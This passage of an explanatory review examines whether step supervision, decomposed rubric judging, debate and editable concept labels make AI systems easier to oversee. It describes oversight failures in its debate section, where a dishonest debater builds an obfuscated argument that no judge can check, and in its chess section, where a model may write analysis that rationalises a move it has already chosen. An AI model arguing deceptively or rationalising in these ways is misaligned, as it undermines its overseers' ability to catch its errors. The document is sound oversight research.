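The win-rate error is the average gap between the model's estimate and Stockfish's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is the share of positions in which the model chose the move rated highest in its own analysis.

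Models trained with the two kinds of reinforcement learning found the best move about equally often, a little over half the time in positions with 27 legal moves on average. But training that rewarded only the move left the analysis worse than it had been after imitation. The Llama-based model's average win-rate error rose to 73 percentage points, while always guessing 50% would never be off by more than 50 points. The Qwen model also began to list the same moves repeatedly, and the average number of different moves it considered fell from 2.20 to 1.65, compared with nearly three when it was trained with verified steps.

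The improved analyses were still not very accurate. Qwen's win-rate estimates were off by 22 points on average, and its predicted continuations mostly differed from the engine's. Changing the weights during training helped most when the model had first imitated a million analyses instead of 10,000. In that case, it reduced the win-rate error to 18.7 points, from 22.0 with fixed weights.

Most of these measures closely resemble what the training rewarded, so improvement on them is not very surprising. For a more independent test, Kim and colleagues had three language models grade analyses from 1 to 5, comparing models that found the best move equally often. Qwen scored 3.42 when trained with verified steps and 2.58 when trained on outcomes alone, and Llama scored 3.27 and 2.27. However, the outcome-only models had not learned the fixed format first, so the format itself may explain part of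 the difference. This is particularly plausible because scores for completeness and clarity improved much more than those for relevance.

The pattern was similar on grade-school mathematics with a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B.

| Training | Right answers | Correct arithmetic in the steps | Answer matches the working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Imitation, then outcome only | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
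| Imitation, then verified steps | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

In Kim and colleagues' figures, the arithmetic in the steps was slightly better after outcome-only training than after imitation, but the working matched the answer less well. Their summary instead describes outcome-only training as degrading the arithmetic.

These results support the view that verified steps make reasoning sounder, at least where a program can check the claims. They provide almost no evidence that verified steps produce better answers, since accuracy improved by less than half a percentage point in all three comparisons.

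### Does this make a system easier to oversee?

The experiments above did not measure whether training a model on step labels helps its supervisors catch more of its mistakes. Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is more likely to produce reasoning people can follow, because it rewards a process that people have endorsed. That is plausible, but someone has to understand the task well enough to endorse the steps. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design, where a developer can optimise a layout by measuring its area and power use, but judging each design decision takes an expert.

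A reward model can help identify which answers to pass to a person. Uesato and colleagues let their system decline to answer when its reward model was least confident. When the model trained to imitate human solutions declined 30% of problems, its error rate on the rest fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. The error rate of the model trained on final answers fell only threefold. With the imitation-trained model, an outcome reward model worked about as well as a PRM, so the benefit didn't depend on having a PRM.

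Sounder reasoning can also make the remaining mistakes harder to notice. After outcome-only training, the Llama-based chess model contradicted its own analysis in nearly 70% of positions, which any reader could have noticed. After training on verified steps, it did so in only 1.5%, but its win-rate estimates were still off by 29 points on average. Because the analysis was now usually consistent, a reader would need a chess engine to detect these errors.

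Agreement between the analysis and the move also doesn't show that the analysis produced the move, because the model could choose a move first and then write win rates that favour it. An overseer could test this as with a concept model, by changing a stated win rate and checking whether the model's move changes.

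## Does splitting a judgment into smaller questions make it more reliable?

In decomposed classification, a designer decides in advance what the small questions are and how to combine the answers, whereas a model that writes out its own reasoning determines which steps to show. Small questions may be easier to answer and check, but combining many answers also creates more chances for error.

### From a policy to a verdict

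Take a content-moderation policy that bans threats of violence against an identifiable person, unless the author is quoting the threat to report or condemn it. A designer could turn it into four criteria, each a yes-or-no question:

1. Does the post describe violence against someone?
2. Is that someone an identifiable person?
3. Does the post present the violence as something that will or should happen?
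4. Is the author speaking for themselves, and not quoting the threat to report or condemn it?

Writing good questions takes expertise. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, cites a Chinese benchmark that needed about three hours of expert time per task. Each question should also cover only one point. A sample criterion in *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) requires a report to state both that pure opinion cannot be defamatory and that opinion implying undisclosed facts can be. A report could state only one of these, so the paper's judge can also answer "partially addressed".

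A language model, called the judge, then answers each question by deciding whether a criterion is met. Chen and colleagues show their judge the whole text and one criterion at a time, and ask it to write out its reasoning and quote the passages it relies on. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) puts all the criteria for a response into one request. This is cheaper, but the judge can see its earlier answers when it gives the next one.

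Suppose a post reads: "Someone sent me this last night: 'I'm coming over with a bat, Dana.' The police have it now." The right answers are $(1, 1, 1, 0)$. Two common rules for combining $m$ answers are

$$\underbrace{y = c_1 c_2 \cdots c_m}_{\text{all must hold}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{y = 1 \ \text{ if } \ w_1 c_1 + \dots + w_m c_m \ge t}_{\text{weighted sum}}$$

where $y = 1$ means "remove", the $w_i$ are weights and $t$ is a threshold. A decision tree instead asks the questions in order and lets each answer determine what to ask next. For this policy, it could stop as soon as a post describes no violence.

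If removal requires all four criteria to hold, Dana's post stays up. A weighted sum with equal weights and a threshold of three would remove the post, even though the policy forbids removing it. Choosing a rule therefore partly involves deciding what the policy means, regardless of how the rule affects reliability.

Weighted sums can hide a fatal fault in the same way. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) scores answers to unsolved medical questions against weighted checklists, and counts a question as solved if the answer earns at least half the points. One checklist, on treatments that target the brain's waste-clearance system in Alzheimer's disease, has seven criteria worth 18 points in total. An answer that wrongly calls such treatments proven loses 3 points. Even if it lost another 3 for not acknowledging that none had entered clinical trials, it would still score 0.67 and pass.

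### How errors combine

Suppose a longer policy has eight questions, and a judge answers each correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. Small error rates add up, as with the Sudoku concepts, so the judge gets all eight answers right for only $0.95^8 \approx 66\%$ of posts. Whether a wrong answer changes the verdict depends on the rule and on the post. The table gives the chance of a correct verdict under two rules.

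| Questions whose true answer is yes | All eight must hold | At least five must hold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 99.96% |
| 7 | 96.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 80% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 85% |

The all-must-hold rule misses a third of the posts that break the policy but rarely removes one that doesn't. The at-least-five rule, a weighted sum with equal weights, can still catch the clearest violations when three answers are wrong. For posts near the threshold, one wrong answer can change the verdict.

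The all-must-hold rule can work better in practice than the figure of 66% suggests. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a response passes only if it meets every criterion. Three attorneys and three models marked 341 criteria across 45 responses. GPT-5.4, which became the benchmark's judge, differed from the attorneys' majority on about one criterion in eight. If its errors were independent, it would mark every criterion of a typical response correctly only 36% of the time. Yet its pass-or-fail verdicts matched the majority's for 86.7% of responses. A wrong mark doesn't always change the verdict, since a response that fails three criteria still fails if the judge misses one of those failures.

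Errors are unlikely to be independent when the same model answers every question. Suppose 4% of posts use slang that the model can't read, so it guesses on all eight questions, and it answers 96.9% of questions correctly on the rest. Its average accuracy is still 95%, but the errors fall on fewer posts, so all eight answers are right for about three-quarters of posts. However, the at-least-five rule misses 2.6% of the clearest violations, up from 0.04% when errors are independent. Correlated errors help the all-must-hold rule but remove much of the protection that a weighted sum offers.

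### When several judges vote

A designer might try to reduce errors by asking several judges and taking a majority. When the judgment is split into several questions, there are two ways to take the majority, and they can give opposite verdicts. Suppose three judges apply a policy that bans a post if it threatens violence and the target is identifiable.

| | Threatens violence? | Identifiable target? | Remove? |
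|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | **no** |

A majority answers yes to each of the two questions, which under the policy means removal, but a majority also votes against removal. This happens even though every judge has applied the policy correctly to their own answers. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because it can also happen in a court with several judges.

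Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions*, asked which procedure is better at finding the truth. The arithmetic is easy to follow for three judges who each answer each question correctly with probability $p$, independently. The chance that a majority is right about one question is

$$M(p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3,$$

which is 0.784 for $p = 0.7$. If both true answers are yes, voting on the questions gives the right verdict with probability $M(p)^2 = 0.61$. A single judge gets both right with probability $p^2 = 0.49$, so voting on the verdict succeeds with probability $M(0.49) = 0.49$.

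| True answers | Vote on each question | Vote on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 61% | 49% |
| One yes, one no | 83% | 89% |
| Both no | 95% | 98% |

Voting on the verdict is more accurate for posts that should stay up, because a judge can be wrong about a question and still vote to keep the post. If all four combinations of true answers were equally common, the two procedures would have almost the same accuracy, about 81%.

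The procedures differ more if the judges also have to be right for the right reasons. Voting on the questions gets both answers right 61% of the time, whatever the true answers are. The chance that a majority of the judges each get both answers right is only 49%. Bovens and Rabinowicz proved that voting on the questions is always better by this standard if the judges are independent and better than chance. They found that it is usually better, but not always, if only the verdict matters. An overseer who plans to read and correct the labels also needs the reasons to be right.

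Adding judges can make a majority vote on the verdict less accurate. If each judge votes to remove a violating post less than half the time, a larger panel is more likely to keep it. This happens when $p$ is below 0.707 with two questions, or below 0.917 with eight.

### Checklists make judges agree

Much of the evidence for decomposition concerns whether different model judges reach the same result. Jeong first had judges score answers on a few abstract dimensions, then had a strong model write five to eight criteria for each question and fixed the list before grading. The rank correlation between judges, which is 1 when they put answers in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, rose from 0.35 to 0.82. Jeong attributes the increase to the judges assessing the same things.

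Malaquias Junior and colleagues had three judges rank 16 models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When the judges gave each response one overall score, the two that differed most put only 7 models in the same place. With yes-or-no criteria, they agreed on 14, and on all 16 after the researchers removed about a third of the criteria. The change is smaller than it sounds because the judges' original rankings already had an average correlation of 0.986. One rule for removing criteria also dropped those that the two best-scoring models failed and the worst passed, so the filtering favoured the existing ranking.

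In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) tested predictions of how Korean courts would rule. They listed the issues each court had considered, and judges marked whether a prediction covered each issue and decided it correctly. Every pair of judges agreed more closely when marking separate issues than when giving one score from 0 to 10, even though they could read the court's full judgment when giving the single score.

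None of these results shows that the judges were right, because judges that share a blind spot can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Jeong had not yet compared the checklist scores with those of human experts. In a separate task, deciding whether a cited paper supported a claim, two of Jeong's model judges had a Cohen's kappa of 0.755 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A preliminary check by non-experts produced kappas of only 0.29 and 0.51.

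Matching scores can hide a disagreement. For one Thai bar exam answer in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three model judges decided that the conclusion was correct, while two human graders decided that it was wrong but well reasoned. One of those graders and two of the models still gave the answer the same mark, 4.

### How often are the judges right?

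Comparisons with experts give some support to splitting a judgment into smaller questions. In *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (2025), a model wrote criteria for grading answers to legal questions, and experts revised only 12% of the criteria. Scores based on the criteria correlated with the experts' judgments at 0.78, compared with 0.35 when a model gave one overall score.

Lee and colleagues compared their judges with lawyers on 44 problems. Two groups of lawyers agreed with each other at 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. The GPT and Gemini models agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74, and one small open model at only 0.20. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the judge they analysed in detail, was too lenient, accepting concepts that resembled the right ones but differed in law.

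In *Legal Research Bench*, the three model judges agreed with the attorneys' majority at kappas of 0.71 to 0.73, while the attorneys agreed with each other at 0.64. Nagl cautions that such comparisons are rarely like for like. A majority is less noisy than a single attorney, so agreeing with it can be easier than agreeing with a colleague.

Some of the improvement probably comes from telling the judge what to look for rather than from splitting up the task. Nagl reviews work by Cope and colleagues, who had GPT-5 grade 205 student answers from four US law exams. When GPT-5 was given a simple instruction to grade, the correlation between its grades and the professors' ranged from 0.66 to 0.80. When it was given the professor's rubric, the correlation rose to between 0.78 and 0.93. Scoring each part of the rubric separately brought no further improvement.

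Splitting a judgment into smaller questions can make it more accurate, but part of the gain may come simply from averaging several answers. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare successful and failed attempts by AI agents at computer tasks. It split "is this correct?" into whether the attempt met the specification, whether its output had the expected form, and whether the logs were free of errors. Gemini picked the successful attempt 75.2% to 76.4% of the time using a single criterion, and 78.3% of the time when all three were averaged. In another test, averaging 16 repeated evaluations, with no change to the question, raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%.

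In principle, different criteria can do something that repetition can't. If $K$ evaluations each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

If a judge's errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of its average score never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, however many judgments are averaged. Using separate criteria lowers $\rho$ only if the judge makes different mistakes on them. Averaging also leaves any constant bias unchanged.

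A good list of criteria doesn't help a judge that can't recognise a serious mistake. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded three model-written judgments from a Polish legal exam, with access to the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis. According to Nagl, it gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the exam committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three. They gave similar marks for style, but GPT-4o overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee found. GPT-4o is an old model, so the gap may be a different size for current judges.

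It is also easier to check whether something is present than whether it is good. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three model judges assessed reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models matched the human labels 96–98% of the time on whether a reasoning step appeared. Their ratings of how comprehensive the reasoning was correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33), though the people hardly agreed with one another about this either. Comprehensiveness had almost no relation to whether the predicted outcome was correct.

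A judge that works on human writing may fail on AI writing. *BenGER* (2026) includes a formal test of whether a judge can replace an expert in grading German legal answers. GPT-5.4-mini passed this test on answers written by people but failed it on answers written by models, which are the ones that matter for overseeing AI.

Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, describe earlier methods that split factual claims into sub-questions as less accurate than classifiers that go straight to a verdict. They trained a small model to write better sub-questions, and it matched models up to four times its size that judged claims without splitting them. Splitting a claim therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but avoiding that loss took training the model to write the questions.

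### When comparing whole answers works better

The strongest results against rubrics come from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality by asking for different degrees of qualities such as depth, precision and completeness. Fifty-one lawyers then either scored the documents with expert-written rubrics or read two at a time and picked the better one.

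Across 30 tasks, the order from the paired comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the order from the rubrics. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7 minutes. The gap in accuracy was much smaller for single judgments. The lawyers preferred the better document in 66.9% of comparisons, and it received the higher rubric score 54.2% of the time, with ties counting as half. Small differences in single judgments can add up to a large gap in the final ranking.

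Documents of different quality earned the same points on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time. The rubrics may have covered features that all three quality levels shared. Length also explains some of the result, because the better documents were usually longer. When the researchers reversed which document was longer, they estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for better documents was associated with length. They note that a more thorough legal document may need to be longer, so the association isn't necessarily bias.

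Paired comparisons are less useful for moderation, where all or none of the posts might be acceptable. They also don't show an overseer which finding to correct. But these results are a good reason to doubt that a list of criteria, even if each is reasonable, captures everything an expert notices.

### Do separate answers reveal the real reasons?

Splitting a judgment might also make a model's stated reasons more faithful, meaning closer to what determines its answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), comparing ordinary chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition. In one, the model wrote sub-questions and answered them in a single text. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answered each sub-question in a separate context, without seeing the original question, and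 then used the answers to reach a conclusion.

The researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the model probably hadn't relied on that reasoning. They also added misleading hints to the prompt, such as examples in which the first option was always correct, and measured how much the hints swayed the model. Factored decomposition was the most faithful overall. It was less accurate than ordinary chain of thought but kept some of the benefit of reasoning step by step.

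This makes sense, because a model that can't see the original question has less opportunity to slant its answers towards a conclusion it already favours. The model that writes the sub-questions can still slant the result by choosing what to ask. The models tested were also from 2023. Even if editing the written reasoning changes the answer, that reasoning may not describe the whole computation.

In the moderation example, the verdict depends on the answers by design, but what each answer is based on remains uncertain. A judge that finds a post offensive might answer yes to all four questions for that reason alone. Human graders show a similar bias, called the halo effect, when their overall impression of a piece of work influences their marks on each criterion.

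### What the separate questions miss

Isolating questions can also remove information that a judge needs. "Bring the bat tomorrow" might be a threat or an arrangement to play baseball, depending on the messages before it. A criterion can be ambiguous when read alone, too. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do better when they know where a criterion belongs in a larger scheme.

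They took correct responses and edited them to break particular criteria. A judge then had to identify exactly which ones were broken. It either saw each criterion alone, saw it together with the broader headings above it, or worked from the top down, checking criteria only under headings where it suspected a problem. The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash are:

| Criteria broken | Each alone | With headings | Top down |
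|---|---|---|---|
| One | 26.8% | 30.8% | 26.8% |
| Several under one heading | 11.7% | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| Several under different headings | 23.9% | 28.2% | 16.4% |

Headings helped in every case, with a second judge as well. Working from the top down, as a decision tree does, never helped, because a judge that wrongly finds no problem at a heading skips the criteria below it. A judge that spots a problem 90% of the time at the heading and 95% of the time at the criterion finds only about 86% of the faults. Judges rarely get a full set of labels right, even when an expert wrote the criteria, as the low figures throughout the table show.

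Qian and colleagues then kept the criteria fixed and changed how they combined the answers. Accuracy at picking the better of two responses stayed between 71.3% and 73.3% across four weighting schemes and two judges. Other ways of combining the answers could still affect accuracy, because all four schemes used weighted scoring and none required every criterion to hold.

Criteria can also depend on one another. Nagl gives an example in which question A, worth 4 points, determines whether question B, worth 6, arises. A student who gives a defensible "no" to A has no reason to discuss B. Marking out of 10 would penalise the student for leaving B out, while marking out of 4 could give full marks for much less work. If the "no" is wrong, everything that follows from it may look wrong too, and German examination law forbids graders to penalise the same mistake twice. Simply adding up independent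 marks can't account for these cases, so someone has to write rules for them.

Roy Dipta and colleagues tested what each question contributes by removing its answer and checking whether another model still reached the right verdict. They counted a question as necessary if removing its answer turned a right verdict wrong, and as harmful if removing it turned a wrong verdict right. When they instead asked a model how relevant each question was, it rated nearly all of them about 0.9, including some that led to wrong verdicts. The removal test can also mislead, because if two questions provide the same essential fact, removing one at a time will make each look redundant, even though removing both would make the verdict wrong.

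### Flaws that no single check finds

Even a perfect judge of small questions can fail if an argument has too many steps to check. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after experiments with debate as a way of supervising AI. In a debate, two AI systems take opposite sides in front of a human judge. One breaks its claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to decide.

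Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument for a false conclusion without either side knowing which step was wrong. They called this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater may be sure that there is a mistake somewhere, but saying so isn't enough to win, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, sound argument and the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart.

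Suppose, for example, that a 600-digit number is the product of two primes that nobody knows. One debater claims that the number is prime, and splits this into claims about smaller and smaller ranges of possible factors, until each claim is about a single number that anyone can check by division. Fast tests can show that the original number isn't prime, so the other debater knows that the argument is wrong. But to identify a false claim, that debater would have to find a factor, and there are far too many candidates to try.

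This problem affects tasks too long for anyone to check in full, which is where Ought hoped that supervising each step would help most. It doesn't arise with four questions about a post, because a person can check all of them.

Later work on debate offers partial solutions. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates that an honest system can win with a manageable amount of computation, even if its opponent has far more. These designs apply when the honest side can carry out the whole argument as a series of steps that a person could check. They don't cover cases like the 600-digit number, where the honest side can tell that the conclusion is false but can't find the flaw.

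The same researchers addressed such cases in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The estimator doesn't need to find the flaw. For the 600-digit number, it can give each range a small probability of containing a factor, so that together these probabilities make it certain that a factor exists. A prover that doesn't know where the factor is can't show that any of them is wrong.

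The guarantee that an honest prover can win depends on its argument being stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. A long argument in which every part must hold is usually unstable. With a thousand independent parts, lowering each part's probability from 100% to 99.9% lowers the chance that they all hold from 100% to 37%.

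## Do people decide better when they can see and correct the labels?

A label that people can correct is useful only if they notice when it is wrong, correct it properly and then make better decisions. Nearly all the correction experiments described so far used a program to make the corrections, so they couldn't test any of this. The few studies with people found modest benefits that depended heavily on the task.

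### Emails and sparrows

The largest study, by Bogani and colleagues, had 705 participants. Of these, 363 classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate, and 342 classified photographs of birds as Le Conte's sparrows or Savannah sparrows, which look similar. Each participant judged ten items under one of four conditions. The first group had no support, and the second saw only the model's verdict. The third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, and the fourth could also switch those concepts on and off and watch the verdict update. The model was right on eight of each participant's ten items, and participants were not told whether their own answers were right.

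| Support | Emails: right answers | Birds: right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Verdict only | 81% | 79% |
| Concepts shown | 83% | 82% |
| Concepts editable | 83% | 83% |

Someone who always accepted the model's verdict would have scored 80%. For emails, all three kinds of support beat no support, but they didn't differ significantly from one another. For birds, only the groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, and their lead over the verdict-only group could be due to chance.

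An overseer is needed most when the model is wrong. On the emails that the model misclassified, people who saw only the verdict were right 55% of the time, and people who also saw the concepts were right 68% of the time. This difference is the study's best evidence that reading labels helps people catch mistakes, but it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Unaided people did about as well as those who saw the concepts, so the concepts seem only to have protected people from being misled by the verdict.

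The bird study didn't replicate this result. On birds the model got wrong, unaided people were right roughly 70% of the time and people who saw the concepts about half the time, based on the reported averages. That difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). The benefit came from the birds the model got right, where people's accuracy was 74% without support, 85% with the verdict and 90% with both the verdict and the concepts.

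### When editing helped

People were more likely to edit a concept when the model had got it wrong. They changed 33% of the bird concepts it got wrong and 5% of those it got right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. People identified 88% of birds correctly when they edited at least one concept and 79% when they edited none. For emails, accuracy was about the same with edits (82%) and without (83%).

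About a third of the people who could edit the labels never did. Without them, the bird group's accuracy was 86%, significantly above the verdict-only group's 79%. But people who edit may be more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out the non-editors didn't produce a comparable improvement for emails. In their tables, though, leaving them out raised the estimated odds of a right answer in both tasks, from 1.4 to 1.9 times the verdict-only group's odds for birds and from 1.15 to 1.4 times for emails. This makes their reply less convincing, and self-selection could explain a good part of the bird result.

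Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts, and actively use the controls. Participants gave the highest confidence rating to 25% of their email answers and 12% of their bird answers, and people who already feel sure about an email have little reason to consult a model. The email concepts were also harder to judge, with two of the researchers agreeing on 74% of them when they labelled the items separately, compared with 90% of the bird concepts. Because the tasks differed in both respects, the study can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of clear concepts.

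Another likely reason editing helped only with birds is that the six bird features all differed between the two species, while the six email concepts weren't enough to determine whether a message was fraudulent. Given the true concepts, the sparrow model identified all 59 test birds correctly, up from 81.4% with its own predicted concepts. The email model improved only from 92.3% to 93%, so even someone who corrected every concept accurately would have gained almost nothing. Developers can check for this before they let anyone edit the concepts.

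In the bird study, Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks. Most of the people who failed were in the unaided group. Those who remained in that group were probably unusually attentive, which would make the support look less useful than it was.

### Agreement without accuracy

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) studied 12 dermatology practitioners diagnosing skin images and 104 lay people playing blackjack. Each practitioner classified ten images as melanoma or a benign growth, with help from a model that used 22 concepts and diagnosed 70% of the images correctly. Seven practitioners edited concepts, making 93 changes. About half of the changes looked like corrections. In the rest, practitioners tried intermediate values or changed a concept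 more than once, apparently to see how the model would respond. Only 14 changes altered the model's diagnosis. Practitioners who edited concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't.

In the blackjack study, the model suggested whether to take a card, stop or surrender. Some players had a model that was 99% accurate, and others had one that was 81% accurate. Of the 52 players who could edit concepts, 23 did, and about two-thirds of their 243 changes were exploratory. Players followed one of the model's suggestions on 86.7% of the moves where they edited and 77.1% of the other moves. But editing did not significantly improve accuracy.

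Agreeing more closely with the model helps only when the model is right, and Furby and colleagues think some players came to trust it too much. With the less accurate model, players who edited the concepts did better than those who didn't (84.3% against 75.7% in one comparison), but this was not so with the more accurate model. Each group had only 13 people. Edits usually made the concepts more accurate but not the model's verdicts, which Furby and colleagues take as a sign that people and the model rely on different concepts.

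The measure of agreement is also lenient. It counts a player's move as agreement if it matches the model's suggestion either before or after the edits, so someone who edits can have two suggestions to match. A player could also keep editing until the model suggested the move they had already chosen. Bogani and colleagues add that the controls may have confused people, because players had to use sliders for yes-or-no facts such as whether the dealer's card was worth 10.

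In blackjack, just showing players the concepts improved their accuracy. With the more accurate model, players who saw the concepts but couldn't edit them chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only the suggestion. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%.

### Trust and over-reliance

People can rely too much on a model whether or not they see its labels. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* describes a test in which 12 dermatologists classified images of moles and melanomas, first alone and then with an AI system's verdict. Their accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%. But when they had first been right and the system was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 39% of the time.

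Labels might help people decide when to reject an AI's judgment, but the evidence is mixed. In Furby and colleagues' study, practitioners agreed with the model on 82% of the images where they edited nothing, although it was right on only 70%. Where they did edit, they agreed with its original verdict 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues infer that editing helped people match their trust to the model's accuracy, but people could equally have edited because they already disagreed.

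In Bogani and colleagues' questionnaires, overall trust didn't differ between the groups, but people who had edited concepts were less inclined than the verdict-only group to say that the model could beat a novice. If anything, their opinion was less accurate, since the model had outscored the unaided participants in both tasks.

Wrong labels can also make people doubt a correct verdict. When people could see the bird concepts but not edit them, each wrong concept seemed to make them less likely to accept the model's correct answer. People who could edit the concepts showed no such pattern. The difference between the groups was barely significant, and Bogani and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. But wrong labels can be common. In testing, the email model detected only 7% of the messages that asked the reader to open an attachment.

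The best evidence that labels help specialists comes from Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. They had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images with only an AI system's verdict, and later diagnose the same images with the features behind the verdict named and marked on the image. The dermatologists' average accuracy across melanomas and moles rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Because everyone saw the plain verdicts first, some of the gain may have come from looking at the images a second time.

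An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), found that explanations of this kind also made dermatologists more confident and more trusting of the system, which is an advantage only when the system is right.

All of these studies used short tasks with only a few possible verdicts, and most participants in the editing studies were lay people. Nobody has shown how a professional would use such labels after months of routine checking. Bogani and colleagues removed the senders' addresses from the emails in their study, because a suspicious address would have let people ignore the concepts. In real oversight, a person's most useful contribution may be knowing something that isn't on the list of concepts.

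### How many labels can people use?

Bogani and colleagues based their limit of six concepts partly on an experiment in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In it, 125 online workers looked at photographs of scenes. Most marked which concepts on a list were present, then guessed which of four categories a model had chosen.

| Concepts on the list | Median time per image | Share of present concepts recognised |
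|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% |
| 16 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% |
| 32 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% |

With longer lists, people spent more time on each image but less on each concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts and 2.2 seconds with eight. Even at 1.4 seconds each, going through the 112 concepts in the usual bird model would take more than two and a half minutes per photograph.

The concepts barely helped people predict the model's choice. Accuracy was between 63% and 65% for all three lists. Workers who instead saw example images for each category got 60% right, in a median of 11.6 seconds.

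Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) treats that number as a strict upper bound and eight as the best number for accuracy. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the limit of 32 is based mainly on which of five list lengths people preferred, and eight was the shortest list in the recognition test. A radiologist who knows the features well might manage a longer list, while someone judging vague concepts might struggle with six.

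### People make labelling errors too

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 people to label every feature group, such as wing colour or beak shape, for two birds each. For each possible value, participants set a bar to show how likely they thought it was. To measure how well these probabilities matched reality, the researchers used the expected calibration error,

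$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where each group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ answers, all given with similar confidence. If someone gives ten features a 90% chance of being present and seven of them are, that group is off by 20 percentage points.

Most people did reasonably well, but partly because they correctly gave zero probability to many rare features, such as purple feathers. They tended to set high probabilities too high and low ones too low. Some apparent errors may not be errors, because the reference labels described the species and not the individual photograph. In other cases nobody could have known the answer, such as when the bird's back was out of view.

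When Collins and colleagues entered these labels into trained models as corrections, some fixed a wrong verdict and others made a right verdict wrong. Models trained only on certain, yes-or-no labels performed poorly when given uncertain ones. Training on uncertain labels helped, but didn't solve the problem. Even a simple answer like "probably" was hard to use, because accuracy could change dramatically with the number the researchers substituted for it.

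### Perfect correctors and real ones

In *NeRD* (2026), a program rather than clinicians carried out the "clinician intervention" on skin images. The program picked out cases where the model had the wrong diagnosis and at least one wrong concept, then replaced the wrong concepts with the dataset's labels. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.8%, with an average of 2.26 corrections per case. A real clinician wouldn't know in advance which diagnoses were wrong. The program also changed only cases the model had misdiagnosed, so it couldn't turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one.

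*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) describes its simulation as idealized and calls for tests with radiologists. Correcting every wrong concept made its model more likely to rank a random positive case above a random negative one, by only 1.1 percentage points for masses but 13.9 points for lung nodules.

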